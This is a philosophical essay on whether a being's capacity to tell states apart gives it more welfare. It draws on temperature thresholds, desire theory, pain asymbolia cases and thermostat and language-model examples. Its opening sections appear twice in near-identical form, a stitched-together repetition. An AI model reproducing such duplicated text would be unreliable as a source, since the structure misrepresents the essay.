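# The discrimination model of welfare: does telling more things apart give a being more to gain?

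## What the discrimination model claims

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. The discrimination model of welfare holds that a being has something to gain or lose because it can tell one state of affairs from another and prefer one of them. On this model, a being that makes finer distinctions has more preferences, and therefore more to gain from having them satisfied.

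Two simple beings live in heated rooms. The first can tell only warm from cold. Rooms at 8 °C and 12 °C both feel cold to it, so moving it from one to the other does it no good. The second can tell ten temperatures apart, from freezing to comfortably warm, and prefers each to the one below, so almost any change in the heating makes a difference to it. On the discrimination model, the second being has more at stake in the heating than the first. The model's name is not standard, and the parts of the idea come from psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation), welfare economics, the philosophy of welfare, and work on animal and artificial minds.

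The argument has four steps:

1. A being can prefer one state to another only if it can tell them apart.
2. Telling them apart gives rise to a preference.
3. More discriminations give more preferences.
4. More preferences give a larger potential for satisfaction.

Step 1 makes discrimination necessary for preference, while step 2 makes it sufficient. Someone can consistently accept step 1 and reject step 2. For example, most people can tell a coin minted in 2019 from one minted in 2020, but hardly anyone cares which they get in their change. Without step 2, step 3 becomes the weaker claim that finer discrimination raises the number of preferences a being could have, which leaves open how many it does have. Step 4 is a different sort of claim because it goes from a number of preferences to an amount of good.

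### Three kinds of discrimination

Discrimination here means the ability to respond differently to two states. Sensory discrimination is telling two stimuli apart by perception, as when a painter sees that two greys don't match. Evaluative discrimination is telling apart how good or bad two states are for oneself, as when a man moves to another chair because his back feels better there, though he couldn't describe any difference between the seats. Conceptual discrimination is distinguishing two states in thought, even if one would experience them the same way. For example, a widow can think of her wedding ring and a perfect replica as different things, and want the original.

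Sensory and evaluative discrimination can easily differ, as responses to temperature show. *An investigation on humans' sensitivity to environmental temperature* (Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues exposed people to temperature changes like those on entering or leaving a building. People who came from 30 °C found 20 °C pleasant, while those who started at 20 °C liked 30 °C better. Physiologists call this alliesthesia, meaning that the pleasantness of a stimulus depends on the internal state of the person who receives it. The ranking reversed even though the two temperatures are easy to tell apart in either direction. So a list of the temperatures someone can distinguish doesn't include their order of preference, which steps 2 to 4 require.

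Conceptual discrimination raises a different difficulty because tests of the senses can't detect it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems could matter morally, discusses reflective agents, which have mental states about their own or others' mental states. Such agents can have preferences about how they relate to one another, and other things being equal, their lives go better when those preferences are satisfied. Two beings with identical eyes and ears could differ greatly in these preferences.

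### Just-noticeable differences and partitions

A standard measure of sensory discrimination is the difference threshold, or just-noticeable difference (JND). A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *7.2 Psychophysics*, defines it as the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect. The German physicist Ernst Weber studied such thresholds systematically in the 1830s. People near a threshold are right only some of the time, so researchers have to choose a success rate to define the threshold. The usual choice is 75% correct, as Simply Psychology's *Just Noticeable Difference (JND) in Psychology* notes, though some researchers use other rates. When there are two possible answers, 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

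Battistel and colleagues measured the JND for room temperature. They had 26 people walk between four climate chambers, whose temperatures drifted within one degree of 24 °C, and asked them each time whether the new chamber was warmer or colder than the last. From 3,120 judgements, they estimated a JND of 0.38 °C at 75% accuracy and 0.92 °C at 95%. If the threshold stays constant from 23 to 25 °C, these people can distinguish about six levels in that range by the first criterion and three by the second. Neither count is the true one, since they differ only because of the success rate the experimenter chose.

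The number of temperatures a person can tell apart also depends on the test conditions. According to *Thermal illusions for thermal displays*, a review of research on the temperature sense, the smallest change people can detect depends on at least the skin's starting temperature, the area and part of the body stimulated, and the speed of the change. In one set of measurements at a skin temperature of 34 °C, this threshold was 0.3 °C for warming and 0.2 °C for cooling. But people don't notice a rise of five or six degrees within the neutral range if the temperature rises by half a degree a minute.

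A partition is the division of possible states into groups whose members a being cannot tell apart. Ay and Löhr (2018) give this idea a mathematical form in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. Ay and Löhr start from two states of the world that an outside observer can distinguish and ask whether the agent's sensors and actuators are rich enough to distinguish them too. If they are not, the agent treats the two states as one. Grouping all states this way divides them into classes. The being that knows only warm from cold has two classes, with 8 °C and 12 °C in the same one, and the finer being has ten.

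Ay and Löhr add that they do not assume an agent's distinctions imply any conscious experience. This makes the partition a good tool for stating step 1, since we can draw one up for a person, a worm or a device on a wall. For the same reason, a partition alone is no evidence for step 2.

Clean classes are an idealisation in any case. With a JND of 0.38 °C a person will not reliably tell 24.0 from 24.2, or 24.2 from 24.4, but will usually tell 24.0 from 24.4, and no division into groups can respect all three facts. (Economists represent preferences with a threshold of this kind by a semiorder.)

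### Hedonism, preferences and the capacity for welfare

The value of a discrimination to a being depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant rather than unpleasant. Preference-based welfare is the view that it goes well to the extent that the being's preferences are satisfied. A climber who is miserably cold on a ridge but exactly where she wants to be is doing badly at that moment according to hedonism and well according to preference-based welfare.

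The four steps are about preferences, so they fit the second view most naturally. A hedonist would have to restate them in terms of how many levels of pleasantness a being can feel. Philosophers usually call the preference view the desire theory. In the simplest form described in *Desire-Fulfilment theory* (Heathwood 2015), what is good in itself for a subject is getting what it wants, and what is bad in itself is not getting it. Heathwood reports that most or all desire theorists would also agree that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit of satisfying it and the worse its frustration. This counts against reading step 4 as only about the number of preferences, since one strong desire to get out of the cold might outweigh forty mild preferences between slightly different warm temperatures.

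In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it from being genuinely attracted to it. He thinks welfare depends on genuine attraction. If he is right, a being that moves towards the warm end of a room has shown discrimination and a behavioural disposition, but may still lack the kind of preference that steps 3 and 4 are about.

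Capacity for welfare is how well and how badly a being's life can go, as opposed to how it is going. A healthy dog shut in a bare kennel all day has poor welfare but the same capacity as a dog on a farm. Step 4 is about capacity, so it does not imply that the finer being is better off. If the finer being sits in the coldest room of all while the coarser being sits in a warm one, only the coarser being's life is going well.

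### Counting the pairs

The third step has some appealing arithmetic behind it. A being that can distinguish k levels of something has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of levels to rank, because each level can be paired with k − 1 others, and k(k − 1) counts every pair twice. Three levels give 3 pairs and ten levels give 45. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, so small gains in discrimination seem to bring large gains in preferences.

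Instead of pairs, one could count the k − 1 steps between neighbouring levels. Or one could follow Ay and Löhr, who treat any combination of classes as a distinction, because a being that knows which class it is in also knows whether that class belongs to the combination. This gives 2^(k−1) − 1 ways of dividing the levels into two sides, leaving out the case where every level is on the same side.

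| Distinguishable levels | Steps between neighbours | Pairs to rank | Two-sided divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 511 |

So the being with ten levels has nine, 45 or 511 times as much as the being with two, depending on the column, and the four steps give no reason to prefer any one column. The threshold problem also affects these figures, since the six levels that the climate chambers yield at 75% accuracy make 15 pairs, while the three levels at 95% make 3.

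Even if everyone agreed to count pairs, a being can tell two things apart without preferring either. Of the 26 people in the climate chambers, 13 said that they usually preferred cold surroundings, 4 preferred warm ones and 9 had no clear preference. All of them discriminated well. This evidence is only suggestive, because they were asked about their usual preferences, not about the chambers, and someone with no general preference may still have liked one chamber better than another. But it is what one would expect if step 2 were false for small differences in the comfortable range.

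Step 4 covers only the potential for satisfaction and leaves out the potential for frustration. Suppose that a being at a given temperature has one preference satisfied for every worse level it has escaped and one frustrated for every better level it is missing. With ten levels, it has nine satisfied and none frustrated at the top, the reverse at the bottom, and six satisfied and three frustrated at the seventh level from the bottom. A being with two levels can only score plus one or minus one. The being with ten levels has more to gain but exactly as much more to lose, and its net scores across all ten levels add up to zero. If it can't control the heating and every level is equally likely, its expected net satisfaction is zero, the same as for the being with two levels.

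I think the most serious problem with the arithmetic is that 45 rankings of one temperature scale need not be 45 separate goods.

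## What the discrimination model claims

Welfare means how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. According to the discrimination model of welfare, a being has something to gain or lose because it can tell one state of affairs from another and prefer one of the two. A being that makes finer distinctions therefore has more preferences, and more to gain from having them satisfied.

On the discrimination model, a being has more at stake when it can tell apart more conditions that matter to it. Suppose two simple beings live in heated rooms. One can tell only warm from cold. Rooms at 8 °C and 12 °C feel equally cold to it, so it gains nothing by moving from one to the other. The other being can tell ten temperatures apart, from freezing to comfortably warm, and likes each better than the one below. Almost any change in the heating makes a difference to it, so on this model it has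 more at stake. The name is not standard, and the parts of the idea come from psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation), welfare economics, the philosophy of welfare, and work on animal and artificial minds.

The argument has four steps:

1. A being can prefer one state to another only if it can tell them apart.
2. Telling them apart gives rise to a preference.
3. More discriminations give more preferences.
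4. More preferences give a larger potential for satisfaction.

Step 1 makes discrimination necessary for preference, and step 2 makes it sufficient. Someone can consistently accept step 1 and reject step 2. Most people can tell a coin minted in 2019 from one minted in 2020, but hardly anyone cares which they get in their change. Without step 2, step 3 is only the claim that finer discrimination raises the number of preferences a being could have, not necessarily the number it does have. Step 4 is a different kind of claim because it goes from a number of preferences to an amount of good.

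### Three kinds of discrimination

Discrimination here means the ability to respond differently to two states. Sensory discrimination is telling two stimuli apart by perception, as when a painter sees that two greys don't match. Evaluative discrimination is telling apart how good or bad two states are for oneself. For example, a man might move to another chair because his back feels better there, even if he couldn't describe any difference between the seats. Conceptual discrimination is distinguishing two states in thought, even if they would feel exactly the same. A widow can think of her wedding ring and a perfect replica as different things, and want the original.

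Temperature shows that being able to tell two stimuli apart (sensory discrimination) does not determine which one a person prefers (evaluative discrimination). *An investigation on humans' sensitivity to environmental temperature* (Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues exposed people to temperature changes like those on entering or leaving a building. People who came from 30 °C found 20 °C pleasant, while people who started at 20 °C liked 30 °C better. Physiologists use the term alliesthesia for the way a stimulus's pleasantness depends on a person's internal state. The two temperatures are easy to tell apart in either direction, but which one people preferred depended on where they started. A list of the temperatures someone can distinguish therefore doesn't include their order of preference, which steps 2 to 4 depend on.

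Conceptual discrimination raises a different difficulty because tests of the senses can't detect it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems could matter morally, discusses reflective agents, which have mental states about other mental states. Such agents can have preferences about how they relate to one another, and other things being equal, their lives go better when they get what they prefer. Two beings with identical eyes and ears could differ greatly in these preferences.

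### Just-noticeable differences and partitions

A standard measure of sensory discrimination is the difference threshold, or just-noticeable difference (JND). Macmillan's textbook chapter *7.2 Psychophysics* defines it as the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person needs to detect them as different. The German physicist Ernst Weber studied such thresholds systematically in the 1830s. People near a threshold answer correctly only some of the time, so researchers have to choose the success rate that marks it. The usual choice is 75% correct, according to Simply Psychology's *Just Noticeable Difference (JND) in Psychology*, though some researchers use other rates. When there are two possible answers, 75% is halfway between the score expected from guessing (50%) and a perfect score.

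Battistel and colleagues measured the JND for room temperature. They had 26 people walk between four climate chambers, whose temperatures drifted within one degree of 24 °C, and asked them each time whether the new chamber was warmer or colder than the last. From 3,120 such judgements, they estimated a JND of 0.38 °C at 75% accuracy and 0.92 °C at 95% accuracy. If the threshold stays constant from 23 to 25 °C, these people can distinguish about six levels in that range by the 75% criterion and three by the 95% criterion. Neither count is the true one, because they differ only in the success rate the experimenter chose.

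The number of temperatures a person can tell apart also depends on the test conditions, including how the skin is heated. According to *Thermal illusions for thermal displays*, a review of research on the temperature sense, thresholds depend on at least the skin's starting temperature, the area and part of the body involved, and the speed of the change. In one set of measurements at a skin temperature of 34 °C, the threshold was 0.3 °C for warming and 0.2 °C for cooling. But people don't notice a rise of five or six degrees within the neutral range if it happens at half a degree a minute.

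A partition divides possible states into classes whose members a being cannot tell apart. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2018) gives this idea a mathematical form. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. Ay and Löhr take two states that an outside observer can distinguish and ask whether the agent's own sensors and actuators are rich enough to distinguish them too. If they are not, the two states are the same for the agent. Applying this test to all states sorts them into classes. The being that knows only warm from cold has a partition with two classes, and 8 °C and 12 °C are in the same one. The finer being's partition has ten classes.

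Ay and Löhr add that they do not assume that an agent's distinctions imply any conscious experience. This makes the partition a good tool for stating step 1, since one can draw up a partition for a person, a worm or a device on a wall. For the same reason, a partition alone is not evidence for step 2.

Clean classes are an idealisation in any case. With a JND of 0.38 °C a person will not reliably tell 24.0 from 24.2, or 24.2 from 24.4, but will usually tell 24.0 from 24.4, and no division into groups can respect all three facts. (Economists represent preferences with a threshold of this kind by a semiorder.)

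### Hedonism, preferences and the capacity for welfare

How much a being gains from telling things apart depends on what makes its life go well. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant rather than unpleasant, while preference-based views of welfare hold that it goes well to the extent that the being's preferences are satisfied. A mountain climber who is miserably cold but is where she wants to be is doing badly at that moment according to hedonism, but well according to preference-based views.

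The four steps are about preferences, so they fit most naturally with the preference view. A hedonist would have to restate them in terms of how many levels of pleasantness a being can feel. Philosophers usually call the preference view the desire theory. In its simplest form, according to Heathwood (2015) in *Desire-Fulfilment theory*, getting what it wants is good in itself for a subject, and not getting it is bad in itself. He reports that most or all desire theorists would also agree that the stronger a desire is, the better it is for the subject to have it satisfied and the worse to have it frustrated. This counts against reading step 4 as only about the number of preferences, since one strong desire to get out of the cold might outweigh forty mild preferences between degrees of warmth.

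In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense (being disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it) from being genuinely attracted to it. He thinks welfare depends on genuine attraction. If he is right, a being that moves towards the warm end of a room has shown that it can tell warm from cold and is disposed to seek warmth, but it may still lack the kind of preference that steps 3 and 4 are about.

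Capacity for welfare is how well and how badly a being's life can go, as opposed to how it is going. A healthy dog shut in a bare kennel all day has poor welfare but the same capacity for welfare as a dog on a farm. Step 4 is a claim about capacity, so it does not imply that the finer being is better off. If the finer being sits in a freezing room while the coarser being sits in a warm one, the coarser being is better off.

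### Counting the pairs

The arithmetic behind the third step is attractive. A being that can distinguish k levels of something has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of levels to rank, because each level pairs with k − 1 others, and k(k − 1) counts every pair twice. Three levels give 3 pairs and ten levels give 45. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, so small gains in discrimination seem to bring large gains in preferences.

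Instead of pairs, one could count the k − 1 steps between neighbouring levels. Or one could follow Ay and Löhr, who treat any combination of classes as a distinction, because if we know an agent's class, we also know whether the agent is inside or outside the combination. This gives 2^(k−1) − 1 ways of dividing the levels into two sides, excluding the case where one side is empty.

| Distinguishable levels | Steps between neighbours | Pairs to rank | Two-sided divisions |
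|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 511 |

Depending on the column, the being with ten levels has nine times, 45 times or 511 times as much as the being with two, and the four steps contain no reason to prefer one column to another. The choice of threshold also affects these figures. The climate chambers yield six levels at 75% accuracy, which make 15 pairs, and three levels at 95%, which make 3.

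Even if everyone agreed to count pairs, step 2 could still be false, because a being can tell two levels apart without ranking them. Of the 26 people in the climate chambers, 13 said they usually preferred cold surroundings, 4 preferred warm ones and 9 had no clear preference. All 26 were good at telling the levels apart. This is what we would expect if step 2 were false for small differences in the comfortable range. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the question was about their general habits, and someone with no general preference may still have liked one chamber better than the next.

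Preferences can also be frustrated. Suppose a being at a given temperature has one preference satisfied for every worse level it has escaped and one frustrated for every better level it is missing, and its score is the number satisfied minus the number frustrated. With ten levels, a being at the top has nine satisfied and none frustrated, and at the bottom it has the reverse. At the seventh level from the bottom, it has six satisfied and three frustrated. A being with two levels can score only plus one or minus one. The finer being has more to gain, but it also has more to lose by the same amount, and its scores across all ten levels sum to zero. If it has no control over the heating and every level is equally likely, its expected score is zero, the same as the coarser being's.

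The scoring rule is itself doubtful, since 45 rankings of one temperature scale need not be 45 separate goods. They amount to a single list of ten temperatures, and the nine comparisons between neighbours determine the other 36. If both beings are in the same warm room, the rule counts nine satisfied preferences for the finer one and only one for the coarser. Nothing in their description implies that the finer one wants the warmth nine times as much, or enjoys it more. It may only divide the same range more finely. Derek Parfit made a related point in 1984 with the example of a drug addict who always has a supply. The addict repeatedly satisfies a strong desire, but few people would think this makes the addict's life better.

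### Why the view appeals

Although the discrimination model leaves much open, one reason to want it is that it requires no prior list of goods. A philosopher who thinks that welfare consists of friendship, knowledge and the like has to defend that list and then decide how it applies to a crab. A defender of the discrimination model asks only what the crab can tell apart and which of those things it would rather have.

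The same question makes sense for any kind of mind. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* treats intentional agents as potential welfare subjects on the desire-satisfaction view. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that artificial language agents already have wellbeing. These agents are language models with the added capacity to observe, remember and form plans. The argument combines leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure with leading theories of wellbeing. It supports extending welfare beyond animals, but does not directly support the claim that finer discrimination means more welfare.

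Discrimination can also be measured, even in creatures that cannot answer questions. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has fewer than 100 neurons for sensing its surroundings, and *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* (Goodman and Sengupta, 2019) describes behaviour that researchers can readily quantify in the laboratory. *The Thermal Stress Coping Network of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that the worm responds to changes as small as 0.01 °C and tends to move towards the temperature at which it was cultivated. That is about a fortieth of the human JND for room temperature, although crawling along a gradient and comparing two rooms are quite different tests. In both cases researchers measure discrimination. They have to infer the preference, and then infer satisfaction from that.

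### Where the argument could fail

Pain that rises by increments too small to notice tests Step 1, because a person cannot tell any level from the next but has every reason to prefer the first to the last. Undiscovered facts, such as a spouse's deception, also test it. The person can distinguish being deceived from not being deceived in thought but will never feel the difference, and philosophers disagree about whether a difference must be felt to affect welfare.

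Step 2 is in question for neurological patients who feel a difference but do not mind it, and for thermostats and language models, which distinguish between states but show no agreed sign of preferring one to another. The example of sugar in coffee is relevant to step 3 because a drinker may be indifferent to each small addition but care a great deal about the total.

The wine expert example is relevant to both step 3 and step 4, since training might add new preferences or merely make old ones harder to satisfy. Two other cases depend on step 4 alone. One is the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to give more to those with finer feeling. The other is the comparison of people with simple animals, some of which detect very small differences but may have little to gain from any of them.

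## Patients who feel a difference and do not mind it

Step 2 of the argument is that telling two states apart gives rise to a preference between them. The dates on coins are a weak test of this, because hardly anyone has a reason to care about them. Pain is a harder test, because most people would expect a preference. Neurologists have described patients who seem to tell a pinprick from a light touch, and to know that the pinprick is the painful one, without caring which comes next. If that description is right, these patients can tell the two apart without preferring either.

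### Pain asymbolia

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage in adulthood, appear to feel pain but not to mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, two doctors in Vienna, first described it in 1928. *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (Jahn and Steinberg, 2020) recounts the case of their main patient, Anna H., a 73-year-old saleswoman who had had a stroke. Her examiners pricked, struck and pinched her all over her body, poured cold water over her limbs and held a flame to her finger. She noticed all of it and at times twitched or rubbed the spot, but she never tried to get away, and she willingly offered more of her body to test. When they asked whether she was in pain, she said yes. "Thank you, that was very good, it hurt me so much," she told them once. She stayed just as friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer.

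Anna H. died three months after her stroke, and the autopsy showed damage to the left parietal lobe, in the upper back part of the brain. By 1930 Schilder had collected eleven cases. He and Stengel took the word asymbolia from earlier work on language disorders, where it meant a failure to connect words or sensations with their meaning, according to Klein and Duval's *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (2023).

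In *Asymbolia for pain*, the best-known later series, Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) studied six patients with damage to one side of the brain, four on the left and two on the right. The damaged area varied but always included the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the side of the brain. They suggested that the injury disconnects the areas that process sensation from the limbic system, which plays a large part in emotion.

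*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes how the team chose and tested these patients. To count as asymbolic, a patient had to be alert and cooperative, have no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, perceive pain normally, and react too little or not at all to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. The team applied heat, heavy pressure, pinpricks and pinches, and threatened the patients with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients flinched little or not at all. None complained or got angry, and some laughed.

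The team also tested three of the six patients with an electric shock of increasing strength. Each patient said when the shock first became painful (the pain threshold) and when it became intolerable (the pain tolerance). The patients' average threshold was 5.1 milliamperes, about 30% higher than the 3.9 average for five healthy people. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people a real difference could easily go undetected. The gap between threshold and tolerance was more than 600% larger in the patients, and a slightly dull sense of pain wouldn't explain a difference that large.

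These patients could therefore say where pain began, yet they hardly objected to going past that point. A threshold is only one boundary, so it doesn't show how finely they could grade pain above it. But suppose one of them could sort shocks into ten levels of painfulness. By the arithmetic of step 3, this patient would have 45 pairs of levels to compare, and could correctly say which level in each pair was more painful without preferring either.

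Not minding pain is different from liking it. One of Schilder's later patients complained of pain when the examiner pricked her finger, but smiled and held out her other fingers for more. Schilder wondered whether such people feel pain as something ambivalent or even pleasant. If they do, they have the reverse of the usual preference, and their cases would not count against step 2. A patient whom Stengel and Otto Pötzl described in 1937 is better evidence against it. According to Griffith and Kind, this patient said of a painful stimulus, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me."

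### What the patients have lost

Philosophers disagree about what is missing in asymbolia. Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007) brought the condition to their attention, thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a separable part that makes it unpleasant and moves a person to act. He argued that people with asymbolia have only the sensation.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Colin Klein argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, rather than a component of pain. His view also explains why patients ignore threats when they aren't in pain, which a missing component of pain doesn't explain. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, mentions a patient who recognised the horn of an approaching lorry, did nothing, and was almost run over. He also reports that all but one of Berthier's patients did nothing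 when the examiners warned them of a painful stimulus.

Bain repeats a comparison of asymbolia to a security system that has detected an intruder. On Grahek's view, the alarm doesn't sound, while on Klein's, it sounds and nobody responds. Bain thinks the alarm is silent because the patient no longer cares about the body it protects. His main objection to Klein is that a patient with an unpleasant pain should at least wince, and Berthier's patients did not. They also reported nothing unpleasant.

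Step 2 fails on all three accounts, because each requires something beyond discrimination before a preference appears. The accounts differ, though, on whether the patient's welfare suffers. If the alarm sounds and nobody responds, the patient has an unpleasant experience but no preference against it. A hedonist would count this moment as bad for her, but someone with a preference-based view would not. If the alarm is silent, both views agree that the pinprick itself does her no harm.

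### How good the evidence is

Only about 30 cases of asymbolia have been reported, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, a review of research on this part of the brain. Many of the patients also had trouble with language, which makes their descriptions of pain hard to interpret. Griffith and Kind point out that Anna H.'s examiners asked her a leading question ("Did that hurt?"). They also note that after one prick to the hand, she answered that it hurt but she didn't know what it was, and that perhaps it was her heart. Two of Schilder and Stengel's patients remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said they hadn't felt it. In a 1948 study, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood.

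Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several different conditions, and that nobody should use it as an example of pain without suffering. Bain accepts that the record is poor, but he counts people as asymbolic only if they say they feel pain. By his definition, the patients who denied feeling pain were insensitive to it.

The objection to step 2 still holds despite this dispute, but it is weaker. Griffith and Kind accept that the patients can distinguish stimuli that normally hurt from stimuli that don't, and can tell sharp from burning or dull, so the patients still discriminate without having a preference. But if they feel no pain, they are indifferent between two painless sensations, which is not much more surprising than being indifferent between two coins.

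The role of the insula is also in doubt. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man, called Roger, who had lost 90% of his insula to a brain infection. He had also lost nearly all of his anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala, two other regions that researchers associate with the emotional side of pain. On four separate days he held a hand in water at 0 °C for as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and he rated the pain at or near the top of the scale every time. So a person can mind pain very much with hardly any insula. Feinstein and colleagues add that no study had replicated the link between insula damage and asymbolia. Their result counts against Berthier's explanation more than against his observations of patients who laugh at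 a pinprick, but it leaves those observations without an accepted mechanism.

If Klein is right, similar cases may be more common than the count of 30 suggests, but they are harder to interpret. Klein and Duval trace a tradition of French research on people who felt detached from their bodies, in whom indifference to pain was one symptom among many. One patient in a 1907 review said that when someone pricked her, it seemed to be happening to another person. Bain mentions people who had lobotomies for chronic pain and said afterwards that they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. These people still winced at new pains, so the operation may only have made them less anxious about the old one.

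### Music without pleasure

Studying musical anhedonia avoids some of these problems, because it occurs in healthy people who can describe their experience. In 2014 Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues identified people who perceived music normally but reported little pleasure from it, and whose bodies showed no emotional response to music that others enjoy. The researchers also tested whether these people were unresponsive to rewards in general by giving them a chance to win money, and found that they responded to it as other people do.

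A person like this may hear that one singer is in tune and another is flat, yet enjoy the first no more than the second. This is a milder case than asymbolia. Someone who takes no pleasure in music can still prefer one song to another for other reasons, such as that it reminds her of her brother or is short. Neither aphasia nor a general loss of interest in good things can explain her answers. She can tell apart the same sounds as a music lover, but has fewer of the preferences that usually come with that ability.

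### An unpleasant feeling that the patient could not describe

The opposite case would be someone who minds a stimulus but can tell very little about it. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999) describes a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the area of the right cortex that processes touch from the left side of the body. When his left hand was stimulated strongly enough with a laser, he reported an unpleasant feeling, but he couldn't say where the stimulus was or describe what it was like.

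Neuropsychologists call a pair of findings like this a double dissociation. If one patient loses one ability but keeps another, the second might be easier or more robust. If another patient shows the opposite pattern, this explanation no longer works, and it becomes more likely that the two abilities depend on partly separate brain processes. Asymbolic patients can recognise a painful stimulus without minding it, and Ploner's patient minded a stimulus that he could barely recognise. If both reports are right, sensory discrimination is not sufficient for a preference, and fine sensory discrimination is not necessary.

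Ploner's patient does not refute step 1. He could tell whether the unpleasant feeling was present, and he needed no finer discrimination than that to prefer its absence. Some philosophers would say that he must also have had at least a crude sensation. Aydede (2017), in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure*, argues that pleasantness and unpleasantness are ways in which a sensation is modified, so they cannot exist without one. On that view, the man had an ordinary pain that he could not locate. The case would then no longer be an example of suffering without sensation, but it would still be an example of suffering with very little sensory detail.

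The evidence for half of the double dissociation is weak because it comes from one patient, and other reports that point the same way add only a little. *Hyperalgesia with reduced laser evoked potentials in neuropathic pain* (1999) describes two patients who found laser stimuli more unpleasant than normal and were poor at locating them. *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, by Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020), describes four people with epilepsy whose seizures set off pain behaviour although they reported no sensation of pain. These four are weaker evidence of a preference, because a person can grimace during a seizure without wanting anything to stop. Heathwood distinguishes a disposition to act from a genuine attraction, and the same distinction applies to aversion.

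### From sensory to evaluative discrimination

A defender of the discrimination model can reply that it was always about evaluative discrimination, or telling better from worse, rather than sensory discrimination. Anna H. could tell a pinprick from a touch by how they felt, but neither seemed worse to her than the other. In the terms of the previous section, the two stimuli belong to different classes in her sensory partition but to the same class in her evaluative one. Ploner's patient had a very coarse sensory partition for his left hand, but his evaluative partition had at least two classes, one for the unpleasant feeling and one for its absence. On this reading, the model gives the right answer about both patients.

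Bain's theory of pain suggests what evaluative discrimination might consist of. He thinks unpleasant pain represents part of the body as damaged or under threat, and also represents that damage or threat as bad. Asymbolic patients' pain represents the damage or threat, but not as bad. The defender can add that step 2 applies only to beings whose experiences represent damage or threat as bad.

Step 2 may now be true by definition. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) holds that a sensation is pleasant if the person who has it wants to be feeling it for its own sake, and he explains pain by aversion in a similar way. If he is right, and if telling two sensations apart evaluatively means finding one more pleasant than the other, then anyone who does so already wants one sensation more than the other. Step 2 would amount to the claim that people who have a preference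 have a preference. No patient could be a counterexample to it, and it would no longer explain where preferences come from.

The same problem can arise without any theory of pleasure. When the man changes chairs for the sake of his back, his moving is an observer's evidence both that he can tell the chairs apart evaluatively and that he prefers the second one.

To give step 2 some content, the defender needs a sign of evaluative discrimination other than the preference itself. Ratings of unpleasantness might serve. Feinstein and colleagues had Roger rate the intensity of his pain in some trials and its unpleasantness in others, and explained the difference by comparing pain to a radio, which can be more or less loud and also more or less bothersome to listen to. A researcher could collect such ratings and see whether people avoid what they rate as more unpleasant. Roger did, since he pulled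 his hand out of the cold water each time. Step 2 would then be a prediction that could turn out false, and it is false of Klein's patients if they have unpleasant pains and no wish to escape them.

Bain would not expect to find such people. He holds that unpleasant pain necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid damage, even if a stronger motive can outweigh it. But it is less clear that recognizing something as good or bad for oneself always provides a motive. A severely depressed man may be quite sure that a walk would make him feel better, yet have no desire to go. If this counts as evaluative discrimination, then step 2 is open to the same objection as before. If it doesn't, the defender has to explain why, and the explanation can't be that the man lacks the preference.

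The reply also makes the model harder to apply, and so gives up much of its appeal. Researchers can measure sensory thresholds in people who are indifferent to the stimulus, in worms, and in artificial systems that sort inputs without feeling anything. Thresholds for how bad something feels are much harder to measure, especially in animals, which can't rate their pain on a scale. A test of how well Anna H. could tell a needle from a fingertip would not have shown that she minded neither.

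## Thermostats and language models: when sorting states amounts to preferring

People with pain asymbolia don't mind pinpricks, but they still want other things. A thermostat may not want anything, even though it sorts states and acts on the result. Suppose it turns the heating on whenever the room falls below 20 °C. It responds differently to 18 °C and 22 °C, which is all that discrimination requires, and it also acts to bring about one rather than the other. If this amounts to a preference, then on a preference-based view of welfare a cold room is bad for the thermostat. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, but philosophers disagree about what the thermostat lacks.

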